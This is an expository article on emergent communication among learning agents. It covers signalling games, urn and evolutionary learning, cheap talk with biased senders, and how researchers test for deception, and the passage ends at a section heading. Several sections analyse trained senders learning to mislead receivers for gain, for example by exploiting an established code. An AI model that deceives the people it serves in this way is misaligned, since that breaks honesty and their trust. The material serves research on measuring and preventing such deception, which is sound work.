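# Emergent communication among artificial agents: when it helps, how it is learned, when it is shared, and when it deceives

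## What emergent communication is, and the four questions

Emergent communication is communication that artificial agents develop among themselves through learning or simulated evolution. An agent here is any program or robot that observes something, acts, and gets a score for the result. The agents can send symbols from the start, but the symbols initially have no meaning or rules of use. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes how symbols gain meaning as the agents play a game. Some researchers study emergent communication to model how human language or animal signalling could have begun, since neither left much of a fossil record. Others want machines that can coordinate in ways no engineer had to specify.

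Two other ways to get machines to communicate are more familiar. One is for engineers to fix the protocol in advance, as they did with Bluetooth and with TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. Noukhovitch (2019), in *What is Emergent Communication and Why You Should Care*, points out that many such protocols were never optimised for their current uses, whereas agents that learn a protocol fit it to whatever their task rewards. The other is to train a program on human text, which is how developers build large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) note that a language model learns the statistics of an existing language, while the agents in this field have to build one because their task requires it. Researchers have since blurred this distinction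 by having language models play the same games.

### A game with three shapes

In Noukhovitch's teaching example, one agent, the sender, sees a triangle, a square or a pentagon, each equally likely. It sends one of three tokens (0, 1 or 2) to another agent, the receiver, which sees only the token and names a shape. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this a signalling game.

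Drawing balls from urns is a standard way to picture how two agents could get from random behaviour to a working code. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes it for a game with two states, and it works the same way with three. The sender has an urn for each shape, each starting with three balls marked 0, 1 and 2. The receiver has an urn for each token, each starting with a triangle ball, a square ball and a pentagon ball. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the shape it sees and sends the token marked on it. The receiver draws a ball at random from the urn for that token and answers with the shape on it. Both put their balls back. If the round succeeds, each agent adds another ball of the kind it drew to the urn it used; otherwise the urns stay the same.

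At first the pair succeeds one time in three, no better than blind guessing. Now suppose that the first shape is a square, the sender happens to draw 0, and the receiver happens to draw "square". The sender's square urn now holds two 0s among its four balls, and the receiver's 0 urn holds two squares among its four. The next time a square comes up, the chance of success is 5/12 (about 42%) instead of 1/3. For triangles and pentagons the chance has dropped a little, to 11/36 (about 31%), because token 0 now tends to bring the wrong answer. So when the pair does get a triangle right, it will more often have used token 1 or 2, and the extra balls go there. The average over all three shapes has risen by only one percentage point, but each success tilts the next draw. After many rounds the pair may well use 0 for square, 1 for pentagon and 2 for triangle, and make almost no mistakes. (It may also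 get stuck with one token doing duty for two shapes, which caps the score at two in three.)

The pair's use of 0 for squares was arbitrary. A different lucky draw in the first round would have pushed them towards a different code. There are six ways to match three tokens to three shapes, and all six earn the full score. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, makes the general point that permuting the signals in a perfect code, in the same way for sender and receiver, produces another perfect code. A code also doesn't have to cover every shape. If the game gave no reward for squares, the pair could leave them without a token and score just as well.

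The choice of code may be arbitrary, but a sender and receiver can use it reliably only if they learned it together. Suppose a sender from one trained pair is matched with a receiver from another, and each pair was equally likely to learn any of the six codes. The two codes are identical one time in six, agree on exactly one shape half the time, and agree on none the remaining third of the time. The mixed pair therefore averages one right answer in three, the same as agents that cannot talk.

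### The terms

The pair's protocol, or code, is the mapping from shapes to tokens and from tokens to answers. Reward is the number each agent gets after a round, and the agents learn only from it. The urns are a simple example of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which actions followed by higher reward become more likely. The neural networks in this field mostly learn the same way, with adjustable numerical weights in place of balls. The tokens are cheap talk, meaning that sending one does not itself lower the sender's reward or commit the sender to anything, and the receiver cannot check it before acting.

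Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide communication into two parts that can be measured separately. Positive signalling means that the sender's messages vary with what it observes or is about to do. Positive listening means that the receiver's behaviour changes with the message it gets. Signalling can appear without listening, even though an agent gains nothing by signalling to another that ignores it. When Lowe and colleagues trained networks on simple two-player games, some agents sent messages that revealed their own next move but had no effect on the other player. A consistent match between messages and situations therefore does not prove that agents are communicating.

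The silence baseline is the score agents reach on the same task when the channel is closed or carries the same token every time. In the shapes game it is one in three, but it can be much higher. If six shapes in ten are pentagons, a receiver that gets no messages can answer "pentagon" every time and be right 60% of the time, so a pair that scores 60% with messages has gained nothing from them. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that a drop in score when the channel is cut proves little, because a channel adds network capacity that may have helped the agents learn even if they never used the channel to communicate. Training a second set of agents with a channel that carries a constant avoids this problem by keeping the networks the same size.

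### Four questions an experiment can answer

1. Does the channel raise reward above silence? Train one set of agents with a working channel and another without, on the same task, and compare their scores.
2. Does learning find a code? Start from random behaviour many times over, and count the runs that end with messages that vary with what the sender sees and that change what the receiver does.
3. Can agents from separate runs understand each other? Pair senders from one run with receivers from another (cross-play), and compare the result with what each agent scores alongside the partner it trained with (self-play).
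4. Does a sender mislead a receiver for gain? Give the two agents different rewards, and look for messages that bring the receiver a worse result, and the sender a better one, than a message true to the established code would have brought. (Stricter definitions of deception exist.)

The first two questions, when communication helps and how it is learned, are easy to confuse. Agents may fail to learn to use a channel even when it would help them a great deal. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes part of this difficulty to a joint exploration problem, because the sender gains nothing from being consistent until the receiver responds, and the receiver gains nothing from responding until the sender is consistent. In other settings, communication offers no advantage to begin with. In a simulation from 2000, Kyle Wagner varied the density of agents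 and food in an artificial world and found conditions under which communicating was no more useful than staying silent. If agents develop no code under those conditions, that is not a failure of learning.

The third question arises only if the answer to the second is yes, but a no to the third doesn't change the answers to the first two. As the arithmetic above shows, two pairs of agents can each have a perfect code and still be unable to understand the other pair's messages. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that independently trained neural network agents have also failed to understand each other's protocols.

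The fourth question depends most on the others, because an agent can mislead only where messages already have a meaning that receivers act on. The shapes game can be changed so that the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver answers "square", whatever the shape was. In an untrained pair, the sender can't exploit this, because the receiver answers every token at random. In a trained pair, the receiver answers "square" to token 0 nearly every time. A sender that now always sends 0 collects almost the full reward, while the receiver's accuracy drops from nearly perfect to one in three. Biologists call this pattern Batesian mimicry. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* treats it as deceptive signalling in which one kind of sender imitates a signal that another kind already uses.

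This also affects the first question, when communication helps. Once the sender always sends 0, the token carries no information, and the receiver could ignore it without lowering its score, which is back at the silence baseline. The third and fourth questions are also easy to confuse. A receiver that gets a token from a stranger with a different code will often act wrongly, and to an observer this can look just like a lie. But in a game with shared reward, the stranger loses too. Before calling a message deceptive, an experimenter has to rule out misunderstanding, starting by checking whether the sender gained.

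### From Lewis to language models

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis held that a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and that it persists because nobody has reason to depart from it while others conform. Driving on the right is an example. Computer simulations of signalling games multiplied in the 1990s, mostly with simple, hand-built agents. Wagner, Reggia and colleagues reviewed them in *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* (2003) and concluded that agents that start without a shared code readily develop one in a very wide range of settings.

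Researchers in the field began using deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, around 2016. In one of the first studies, Lazaridou and two co-authors showed a sender network two photographs, drawn from about 500 categories of object, with one marked as the target. The sender sent a single symbol to a receiver network, which had to pick out the target. The networks learned to do this with success in the game as their only training signal. Baroni, Dessì and Lazaridou (2022) described a shift of emphasis from small networks that invent a code from scratch to large pre-trained models. Researchers now pursue both approaches. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization (2026)* has language models play a referential game, in which the receiver must pick the sender's object out of several candidates. The models stay fixed, and only their written instructions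 change. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of small networks in which every agent both speaks and listens. They argue that the usual designs, with two agents or with fixed roles, cannot capture how a community comes to share a language.

### What each kind of evidence can show

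Game theory offers proofs that cover every pair of agents meeting their assumptions, which no number of experiments can do. A proof can show which codes would be stable once agents had them, but proving that a code is stable doesn't show that agents would ever reach it. Skyrms follows a population step by step and finds that with three states, even equally likely ones, some populations settle on codes that lump two states together. Stability alone might lead one to expect that evolution would almost always end in a perfect code.

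Simulated evolution, including work with robots, fills some of that gap. The experimenter copies the better-scoring agents into the next generation with small random changes, and puts them in a world with food, predators or rivals, where signals can matter for something besides the signalling game itself. Such a result shows that certain conditions are enough for signalling to arise, but not that signalling in any animal evolved that way. Wagner and colleagues found it curious that nearly every simulation they reviewed had succeeded, and complained that few had proper controls. If researchers mostly pick tasks where communication helps, we can infer little from their many successes about how often it helps.

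Neural networks can handle photographs and far larger vocabularies, but their codes are hard to interpret. Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the photograph game in 2018 and then tested the trained agents on blobs of random noise. The agents communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the pictures, so their symbols were very unlikely to be words for "dog" or "car". Lazaridou and Baroni think the agents were probably comparing shallow visual properties of the two images. High scores are therefore good evidence that a code works, but not of what its symbols mean. There is less evidence about deception because most experiments give all agents the same reward, which Peters (2025) lists as one of the field's main limitations in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*.

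Language-model agents are the closest of the four to the systems that companies deploy, but they also start with the most prior knowledge. In one experiment, pairs of language models earned a reward for choosing the same word, and whole populations converged on one. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training text and reproduced the known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the experiment, agree in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the concern is real and may spoil some experiments, but deny that it rules out studying group dynamics that really are new.

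The objection is serious for the second question, which is about whether agents found a code or already had it. It applies less to studies that ask models to make up a vocabulary, as *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models (2026)* does with pictures of flags, though the models still use everything they have absorbed about how languages work. It matters much less for the fourth question, because a receiver loses just as much to a trick the sender remembered from its training text as to one the sender worked out itself.

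## Signalling theory when interests are shared

The shapes game is one of a family of games that Lewis devised to answer an objection from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine doubted that conventions could be the source of meaning, because people would need a language to agree on their first conventions. Lewis replied that a convention can also arise without agreement, when agents who gain by coordinating interact repeatedly.

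### The formal game

A Lewis game has n states, each with a fixed probability, a set of messages, and n actions, exactly one of which is right for each state. As in the shapes game, the receiver sees only the sender's message, and both players get 1 if the action is right and 0 otherwise. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, writes the sender's strategy as a function s from states to messages and the receiver's as a function r from messages to actions. The common payoff is then the probability that the receiver's action, r(s(i)), is right for the state i.

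With three states and three messages, the sender has 27 strategies (three possible messages for each of three states) and the receiver also has 27. Agents may also randomise, for example by sending token 1 for half the pentagons and token 2 for the other half.

### What a channel is worth

When the three shapes are equally likely, the agents average 1/3 of a point per round without communicating and 1 point with a perfect code, so the channel adds at most 2/3. If they have only two tokens, the receiver can give at most two different answers, so the best average is 2/3 and the channel adds at most 1/3.

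The value of a channel also depends on what the receiver already knows. A receiver that can see the shape scores 1 without messages, so messages add nothing. If it sees the shape clearly in only half the rounds, it scores 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3 without messages, which leaves 1/3 for messages to add. Unequal probabilities also raise the score without messages. When 90% of the shapes are pentagons, a receiver that always guesses pentagon scores 0.9, so even a perfect code adds only 0.1. These figures are the most that a code could add, and agents may never find a code that achieves them.

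### Equilibria, good and bad

Lewis called a perfect code a signalling system. Huttegger shows that signalling systems are exactly the strict equilibria of the game, in which any agent that changes its strategy alone does worse. This is why a perfect code tends to stay once it is in place.

Pooling is the other extreme. The sender sends 0 whatever it sees, and the receiver answers "square" whatever it hears. They score 1/3, the same as without communication, but neither can improve the score by changing its strategy alone, because the receiver ignores the signal and the signal carries no information.

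With three or more states there are also equilibria in between, which theorists call partial pooling. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, give an example that translates into shapes and tokens like this:

| Shape | Token sent | Receiver's answer | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 | "triangle" or "square", half the time each | 1/2 |
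| Square | 0 | "triangle" or "square", half the time each | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 1 or 2, half the time each | "pentagon" | 1 |

The average success rate is 2/3, and neither agent can raise it by changing its strategy alone. For a triangle or a square, the sender's token 0 works half the time, and tokens 1 and 2 never work because the receiver answers "pentagon" to both. For a pentagon, tokens 1 and 2 already work every time. When the receiver gets a 0, the shape is equally likely to be a triangle or a square, so the receiver can't be right more than half the time. When it gets a 1 or a 2, it is already right every time.

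The agents have enough tokens for a perfect code, such as 0 for triangles, 2 for squares and 1 for pentagons. But if the sender switches to that code first, the receiver answers "pentagon" for every square, and the score drops from 2/3 to 1/2. If the receiver switches first, it gets half the pentagons wrong, and the score also drops to 1/2. They would have to switch together, and they can arrange that only through the code they are trying to fix.

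Larger games can have much worse traps. *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* (Hofbauer and Huttegger, 2008) describes an equilibrium in which n − 1 messages all stand for a single state, and the remaining message covers the other n − 1 states. The agents succeed 2/n of the time. With ten states, that is 20%, compared with 10% without communication and 100% with a perfect code.

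### Evolution under the replicator dynamics

Predicting which equilibrium agents reach requires a dynamic, a rule for how strategies change over time. The standard rule for natural selection is the replicator dynamics. Senders from one very large population meet receivers from another at random, and each agent has one fixed strategy. A strategy's share of its population grows if its users earn more than the population's average and shrinks if they earn less. If x is the strategy's share, W its payoff and A the average payoff, x changes at the rate x(W − A). Individuals do not learn in this model, although Huttegger notes that the same equation can describe agents that imitate their more successful neighbours.

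With two equally likely states, almost every starting mixture leads to a perfect code; a mixture picked at random has probability zero of being an exception. Huttegger and colleagues explain why. Because sender and receiver always earn the same, selection never lowers the average payoff, and the populations must eventually approach some equilibrium. Every equilibrium other than the two perfect codes is unstable. For example, when messages carry no information, everyone earns 1/2. A few senders and receivers with a perfect code of their own earn 1/2 with the rest of the population and 1 with each other, so they multiply.

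This can fail with as few as three equally likely states. In simulations by Huttegger and colleagues, about 4.7% of random starting points led to partial pooling, and those runs would not have escaped it given more time. Huttegger and, independently, *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language* (Pawlowitsch, 2006) proved that a nonzero fraction of starting points get stuck in this way in every game with three or more equally likely states.

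In the trap, some senders use the spare token, token 2, for pentagons, and some receivers answer "square" to token 0. This keeps the population there, because mutants that give token 2 a new meaning lose points with the natives, and while they are rare they meet hardly anyone else. Suppose instead that all senders used token 1 for pentagons, leaving token 2 idle, and that all receivers answered "triangle" to token 0, so that nobody ever named a square. A few mutants could then use token 2 for squares without losing points, since the natives get every square wrong anyway and never send token 2. The mutants would score 1 among themselves and take over. Pawlowitsch derives the general rule that a code can't hold out against such mutants if it has both an idle message and a state that receivers never name.

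The traps are less worrying than they might seem from the proofs, because they are fragile. Within a trap, the two tokens for pentagons do equally well, so selection does not control how many senders use each. The population can drift by chance until no sender uses one of the tokens, and then a perfect code can invade. When Huttegger and colleagues added mutation at a rate of 1% or 0.1% to the three-state game, every simulated run ended close to a perfect code.

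Small populations reach a perfect code less often. Huttegger and colleagues also simulated the Moran process, in which the population size is fixed and at each step one strategy, chosen with odds that favour high payoffs, replaces that of a randomly chosen individual. With three states and no mutation, populations of 10,000 senders and 10,000 receivers reached a perfect code in 93% of runs, compared with 86% for 1,000 of each and 41% for 100 of each. A mutation rate of 5% raised the figure for the smallest populations to about 80%, but also caused constant errors. *Finite populations choose an optimal language* (Pawlowitsch, 2007) proved that perfect codes are the only strategies that selection protects in a finite population, which is consistent with the finding that mutation helps.

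Unequal probabilities can prevent communication from evolving even with two states. If one state occurs 90% of the time, receivers that always guess it score 0.9 whatever the senders do. When half the senders use one perfect code and half use the other, receivers that act on the messages score only 0.5, so selection removes them. Listening does better than guessing only if more than 90% of these senders share a code, and without listeners, selection favours neither code. *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter by Skyrms, adds that pooling becomes more likely as the probabilities grow more unequal. The loss from pooling also shrinks, because always guessing the common state is right more often.

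Mutation eliminates pooling less reliably here. Hofbauer and Huttegger find that the outcome depends on how often receivers mutate (or, outside biology, experiment) relative to senders. If p is the probability of the more common state and mutation is rare, pooling remains stable when the ratio of receiver to sender mutation is below 2(1 − 2p)²/(1 − 2p + 2p²). For p = 0.9, receivers have to mutate more than about 1.56 times as often as senders to make pooling unstable. With equal rates, pooling is unstable up to p of about 0.79. Intuitively, when a few senders stumble on a useful signal, enough receivers have to be trying out responses to notice it.

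### Learning with urns

The urns from the shapes game, where each success adds a ball for the choices that led to it, model two individuals learning rather than a population under selection. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues gave the first rigorous analysis in *Learning to signal*, for two equally likely states and two messages. With probability 1, the share of successful rounds tends to 1. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, each of the two perfect codes emerges with probability 1/2.

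The core of the proof is short. Call the states 1 and 2 and the messages A and B, and let a1 be the fraction of all the sender's balls that are A-balls in urn 1, with a2, b1 and b2 defined likewise. Let Q = a1·b2 − b1·a2. Q is positive when the pair favours "A for 1, B for 2", negative when it favours the reverse, and zero when the messages carry no information. The chance of success in the next round is 1/2 + Q²/(2D), where D is the product of the two sender urns' shares of the sender's balls and the two receiver urns' shares of the receiver's balls. A preference in either direction therefore does better than guessing. After a single success, the chance is 37/72, or about 51.4%. Argiento and colleagues show that the expected change in Q has the same sign as Q, so a preference tends to grow. The harder part is proving that the randomness of the draws always moves the pair permanently away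 from Q = 0.

They left the three-state game open. Their simulations sometimes seemed to settle into partial pooling, but learning was so slow that they doubted whether the pooling was real. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, settled the question for any number of equally likely states. The pair's expected score rises on average and converges. The final code always splits into separate clusters, each of which is either one message with the states it covers or one state with the messages that stand for it. Learning has a positive probability of ending in any such arrangement, including the 2/3 trap in the table.

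Each cluster adds 1/n to the score. Three states and three messages form either two or three clusters, so urn learners end up with a score of either 2/3 or 1. With n states and n messages there are always at least two clusters, so every pair eventually scores at least 2/n, which is twice what it would score without communicating. The theorem does not give the probability of each outcome.

The evidence on unequal state probabilities comes from simulation. Argiento and colleagues saw runs with two states in which the receiver learned to ignore the messages and always name the more likely state. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* reports that unequal probabilities make pooling more likely under urn learning.

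### Why strangers should misunderstand each other

In the shapes game, a sender and a receiver from separately trained pairs averaged one right answer in three. The same reasoning applies to games of any size. A game with n states and n messages has n! perfect codes, because the first state can take any of n messages, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on. With ten states, there are 3,628,800. Nothing in the game favours one code over another, so two separately formed codes are like two independent random draws.

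For any given state, the chance that the second code uses the same message as the first is 1/n. Adding this up over n states gives n × 1/n = 1, so two random codes agree on one state on average, however many states there are, and the mixed pair scores an average of 1/n. With two states, no pair scores the average, because the codes either match completely or fail every time. With ten states, about 37% of pairs agree on no states.

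Strangers gain nothing from talking when the states are equally likely, because the silence baseline is also 1/n. If some states are more likely than others, talking lowers their success rate. For example, if 60% of the shapes are pentagons, a receiver that trusts a stranger's tokens still averages one in three, while it would be right 60% of the time by ignoring them and always guessing pentagon.

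The prediction assumes that agents have no reason to favour one code over another. Lewis thought they often would, because one signal may stand out. His example was a scarecrow sunk up to its chest in quicksand to warn the next traveller. Huttegger objects that the traveller must already take the scarecrow to represent a person, which is part of what needed explaining. This is a fair objection to salience as an account of where meaning first comes from, but it has less force for two agents that already share some bias or history. Such agents might well beat 1/n.

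### Where large networks differ

In a Lewis game the agents start with a ready-made list of states, but a neural network that gets photographs has to learn which differences between them matter. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) cites experiments in which networks solved the game from raw pixels but tended to settle on vocabularies fitted to that game.

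The urn model also has a separate urn for every state, so a success with squares does not change how the sender signals triangles. A network uses the same weights for every picture, so training on one changes its messages for others. This may let it produce useful messages for pictures it has never seen, for which an urn learner would have no urn, but it may also undo earlier learning. The convergence theorems do not cover either effect, or the joint exploration problem in the form that networks face it.

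These results are also harder to apply to large problems. The results on evolution assume that every strategy is present from the start, at least in small numbers. Ten states and ten messages already allow ten billion sender strategies, and when the states are photographs the assumption is unrealistic. The urn theorems describe what happens after unlimited practice, but a network may never see the same photograph often enough for that limit to be a useful guide to its behaviour.

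Zubek and colleagues make the more basic criticism that these models treat meaning as a mapping from objects to tokens and neglect how signals guide action. They contrast these models with experiments in which robots signal with coloured lights, obstacles can block the signals, and communication is closely connected with moving and looking for food.

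## Signalling theory when interests conflict, and what counts as deception

In a Lewis game the sender has no reason to mislead, because the sender loses a point whenever the receiver does. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium with free messages gives each player the payoff they would get from babbling, the usual name for pooling in which receivers ignore the messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, credits Thomas Schelling with noticing this contrast in 1960. Most interesting cases lie between the two, and the standard model of them is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

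### A sender that wants slightly too much

Suppose a scout has to tell a courier how far along a road to leave a parcel. The right spot, t, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the scout sees it. The scout sends a message and the courier chooses a spot, y. The courier loses (y − t)². The scout loses (y − t − b)², so it wants the parcel left a distance b beyond the right spot. We call b the scout's bias and set it to 0.05 here.

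Exact reporting is unstable. If the courier treated each report as exact, the scout would add 0.05 to it and reduce its own loss from 0.0025 to zero. A courier that expected this would subtract 0.05, the scout would then add 0.1, and so on.

Vague reports can last because they don't let the scout exaggerate by just a little. Suppose different messages send the courier to different spots, and consider two neighbouring spots. At some value of t, the cut point, the scout is indifferent between them, so its favourite spot, t + b, lies halfway between the two. Below the cut point it prefers the nearer spot, and above it the further one. Each message therefore stands for one continuous stretch of road, and the courier does best to aim for the middle of that stretch. Together, these conditions make each stretch 4b longer than the one before it.

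With b = 0.05, each stretch is 0.2 longer than the last. Three stretches of length L, L + 0.2 and L + 0.4 must add up to 1, so L is 0.133.

| Right spot | Message | Courier goes to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.133 | "near" | 0.067 |
| 0.133 to 0.467 | "middle" | 0.300 |
| 0.467 to 1 | "far" | 0.733 |

At the first cut point, 0.133, the scout would like the parcel at 0.183, which is equally far from 0.067 and 0.300. A fourth message won't fit: even if the first stretch had no length, the other three would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. In general, N messages fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1, however large the vocabulary. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that a bias of 0.1 leaves room for two messages, and a bias of 0.25 or more leaves only babbling.

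The game also has an equilibrium with two messages, cut at 0.4, and one in which messages carry no information. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) fixes incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, though the theorem itself was correct.

The courier's average loss is 0.016 with three messages, 0.023 with two and 0.083 with babbling. These figures come from a formula in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that uses language models as the sender. The scout's average loss is always the courier's plus b², so both prefer the more informative code. The scout would do better still if it were unable to exaggerate. Under exact honest reports it would lose 0.0025 per round, all of it from the bias, against 0.018 with three messages, where most of the loss comes from the courier's justified suspicion.

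Artificial agents often face a short list of states instead of a continuum, and then a small bias may do no harm. If the road has four possible spots a quarter apart, the smallest possible exaggeration moves the parcel by 0.25, which is worth it only if b exceeds 0.125. In Wolitzky's example b is 3/16. A scout that sees 0 and reports 1/4 then misses its favourite spot by 1/16 instead of 3/16, so full honesty breaks down. (Experimenters have since tested the theory on neural networks, with the states arranged in a circle.)

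### How much common interest talk needs

The scout can say something useful because it wants the parcel in a different place when it sees 0.1 than when it sees 0.9. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, lists this as a necessary condition: senders with different information must want different things from the receiver. Job applicants don't meet this condition, because able and unable applicants both want the job.

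In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) prove a result of this kind for two groups that distrust each other. One member of each group chooses peace or conflict. Before they choose, one of them sends the message "dove" or "hawk", which does not itself change the payoffs. Normal agents get 1 from mutual peace, 0 from mutual conflict, a payoff between 0 and 1 from attacking a peaceful opponent, and a negative payoff from staying peaceful under attack. Bad agents always attack.

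Suppose "dove" made the receiver more likely to choose peace. Every sender would then say it. Bad senders gain more from a peaceful victim than from one that fights back, and normal senders also do better against a peaceful receiver, whatever they plan to do themselves. But if everyone says "dove", the word carries no information and the receiver has no reason to respond to it, so only babbling is left, no matter how few agents are bad.

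The argument assumes that all senders want more of the same thing. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, earns the same from either, and faces a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer won't believe praise for both, but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller has no reason to lie about that. If the value of each good, and of walking away, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, naming the better good raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust. A seller with a slight private preference for selling one of the goods might say that one is better whether or not it is.

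Kinship can also provide enough common interest for signals to be useful. Biologists study begging with the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Sobel also analyses. Suppose a chick survives for certain if its parent feeds it and with probability t if not, while feeding lowers the parent's own fitness from 1 to 0.8. Each gives the other's fitness half the weight of its own. The chick then wants food whenever t is below 0.9, but the parent prefers to feed it only when t is below 0.6. If t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, begging can still guide the parent, even if it doesn't reduce the chick's fitness. Begging chicks have an average t of 0.45, so the parent does best to feed them. A quiet chick has a t of at least 0.9, so the parent does best not to feed it. The parent also feeds begging chicks with t between 0.6 and 0.9, which it would prefer not to feed, because it can't tell them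 from needier ones.

In 2013, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Manolo Martínez sampled a large number of small signalling games to find out how typical such cases are. They measured how closely sender and receiver agreed in ranking the receiver's possible actions. The share of games with at least one informative equilibrium rose steadily with agreement. A few games had one even at zero agreement. This doesn't contradict the zero-sum result, because two players can rank the actions in opposite orders and still differ in how much they care about each, which can make a bargain possible. More common interest generally makes informative signalling more likely, but there is no sharp threshold below which it is impossible.

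### What can make a message believable

One remedy is a signal that takes more to fake than the sender would gain from faking it. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used the idea to explain why employers might value a degree that teaches nothing useful, and in 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is believable because it is a handicap. In Alan Grafen's later mathematical model of Zahavi's idea, honesty is stable if the signal harms a poor-quality animal more than a high-quality one.

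Suppose one applicant in four is able, a job is worth 1 to any applicant, and a degree costs an able applicant 0.1. If a degree costs the others more than 1, only able applicants will get one, so employers can trust it as a sign of ability. The degree is reliable because it would cost the other applicants more than the job is worth, even though it costs able applicants only 0.1.

If a degree costs less able applicants only 0.2, full honesty fails, because they would gain by faking. In 2013, Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger drew attention to hybrid equilibria, in which signals are partly honest and costs can be small. In this example, all the able applicants and a third of the rest get degrees, so half of all graduates are able. An employer that gets 1 point for each right decision is then indifferent between hiring a graduate and not, and hires one graduate in five. The expected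 gain from faking therefore equals its cost of 0.2, so the less able are also indifferent between getting a degree and not.

A degree carries information in this equilibrium, since it raises the chance that an applicant is able from 25% to 50%. But the employer gains nothing from it, because its hiring decisions are right 75% of the time, the same as if it hired nobody. Only the able applicants benefit. So evidence that a signal carries information, or even that receivers act on it, does not show that the signal makes receivers better off.

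A small penalty for lying can also help select among existing equilibria. If the penalty grows with the size of the lie, and higher states go with higher messages and higher actions, only the three-message code survives in the scout's game at b = 0.05. Wolitzky reports that a small chance of meeting an honest scout and a credulous courier has the same effect.

A receiver can also gain information from competition between senders. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two informed senders with opposed interests who lose more the further their reports are from the truth. The model has no babbling equilibrium, but some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, the receiver has some chance of learning almost any state exactly, and both senders report the truth in sufficiently extreme states.

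Repetition can help more than any of this if the receiver eventually learns the state. Suppose the courier finds out the right spot after each delivery, and will ignore the scout forever after one false report. Exaggerating raises the scout's payoff by 0.0025 once, and being ignored lowers it by 0.083 in every later round. The scout then does better by reporting exactly as long as the chance of another round is above about 3%. If the courier instead responds to a false report by going back to the three-message code, which is a milder punishment, the chance has to be above about 14%. Both figures assume that the courier can reliably tell a false report from a true one.

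Reputation can also preserve distrust. In a version of Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, peace overtures and their outcomes sometimes become public. After a public failure, conflict can continue permanently, because attacking is the best reply to an opponent who will attack.

Finally, a sender may be able to commit to a disclosure rule before it knows the state. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in 2011, under the name Bayesian persuasion. In their main example, which Garrido-Merchán works through, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfectly accurate investigation, the judge convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can get more convictions by committing to an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent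 ones. Those innocent defendants also make up 30% of the total, so a defendant reported "guilty" is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts all 60%.

The judge knows the rule and correctly infers the probability of guilt from every report, but is right 70% of the time, the same as with no investigation. If the prosecutor were not committed to the rule, they would report "guilty" every time and the judge would ignore the reports.

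A scout that could commit would reveal everything, however large its bias, because its average loss is the courier's average loss plus a constant. Commitment therefore does not always lead to selective noise. What a committed sender reveals depends on whether it gains from the receiver's mistakes.

### Codes that never settle

These results describe equilibria. Garrido-Merchán concludes from them that an informative code that isn't an equilibrium will not survive training, whatever the network's architecture. That is reasonable if training converges, but training may not converge when interests conflict.

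Elliott Wagner (not the Kyle Wagner of the foraging simulations) gave a counterexample in 2012. He let senders and receivers evolve under the replicator dynamics in a zero-sum signalling game with payoffs like those of rock-paper-scissors. At equilibrium the messages would carry no information. But the populations move chaotically without ever reaching equilibrium, and their messages continue to carry some. Roughly, when senders favour one token in some state, receivers that exploit the habit multiply. Senders with a different habit then have an advantage, until receivers that exploit that habit multiply in turn.

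Something similar seems to happen to individuals that learn by reward. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) applies reward-driven learning to a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with finitely many states. With a bias large enough to matter, every simulation ended in cycles. In one phase, the lowest senders' original message appeared almost only in occasional random experiments. Presumably low senders kept switching to messages that earned them a higher response, until those messages no longer did.

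So the limit of three messages at b = 0.05 applies to codes that both sides have stopped revising. It need not hold while the agents are still learning, and a code recorded during that time may soon be out of date.

### Lying, withholding and using a cue

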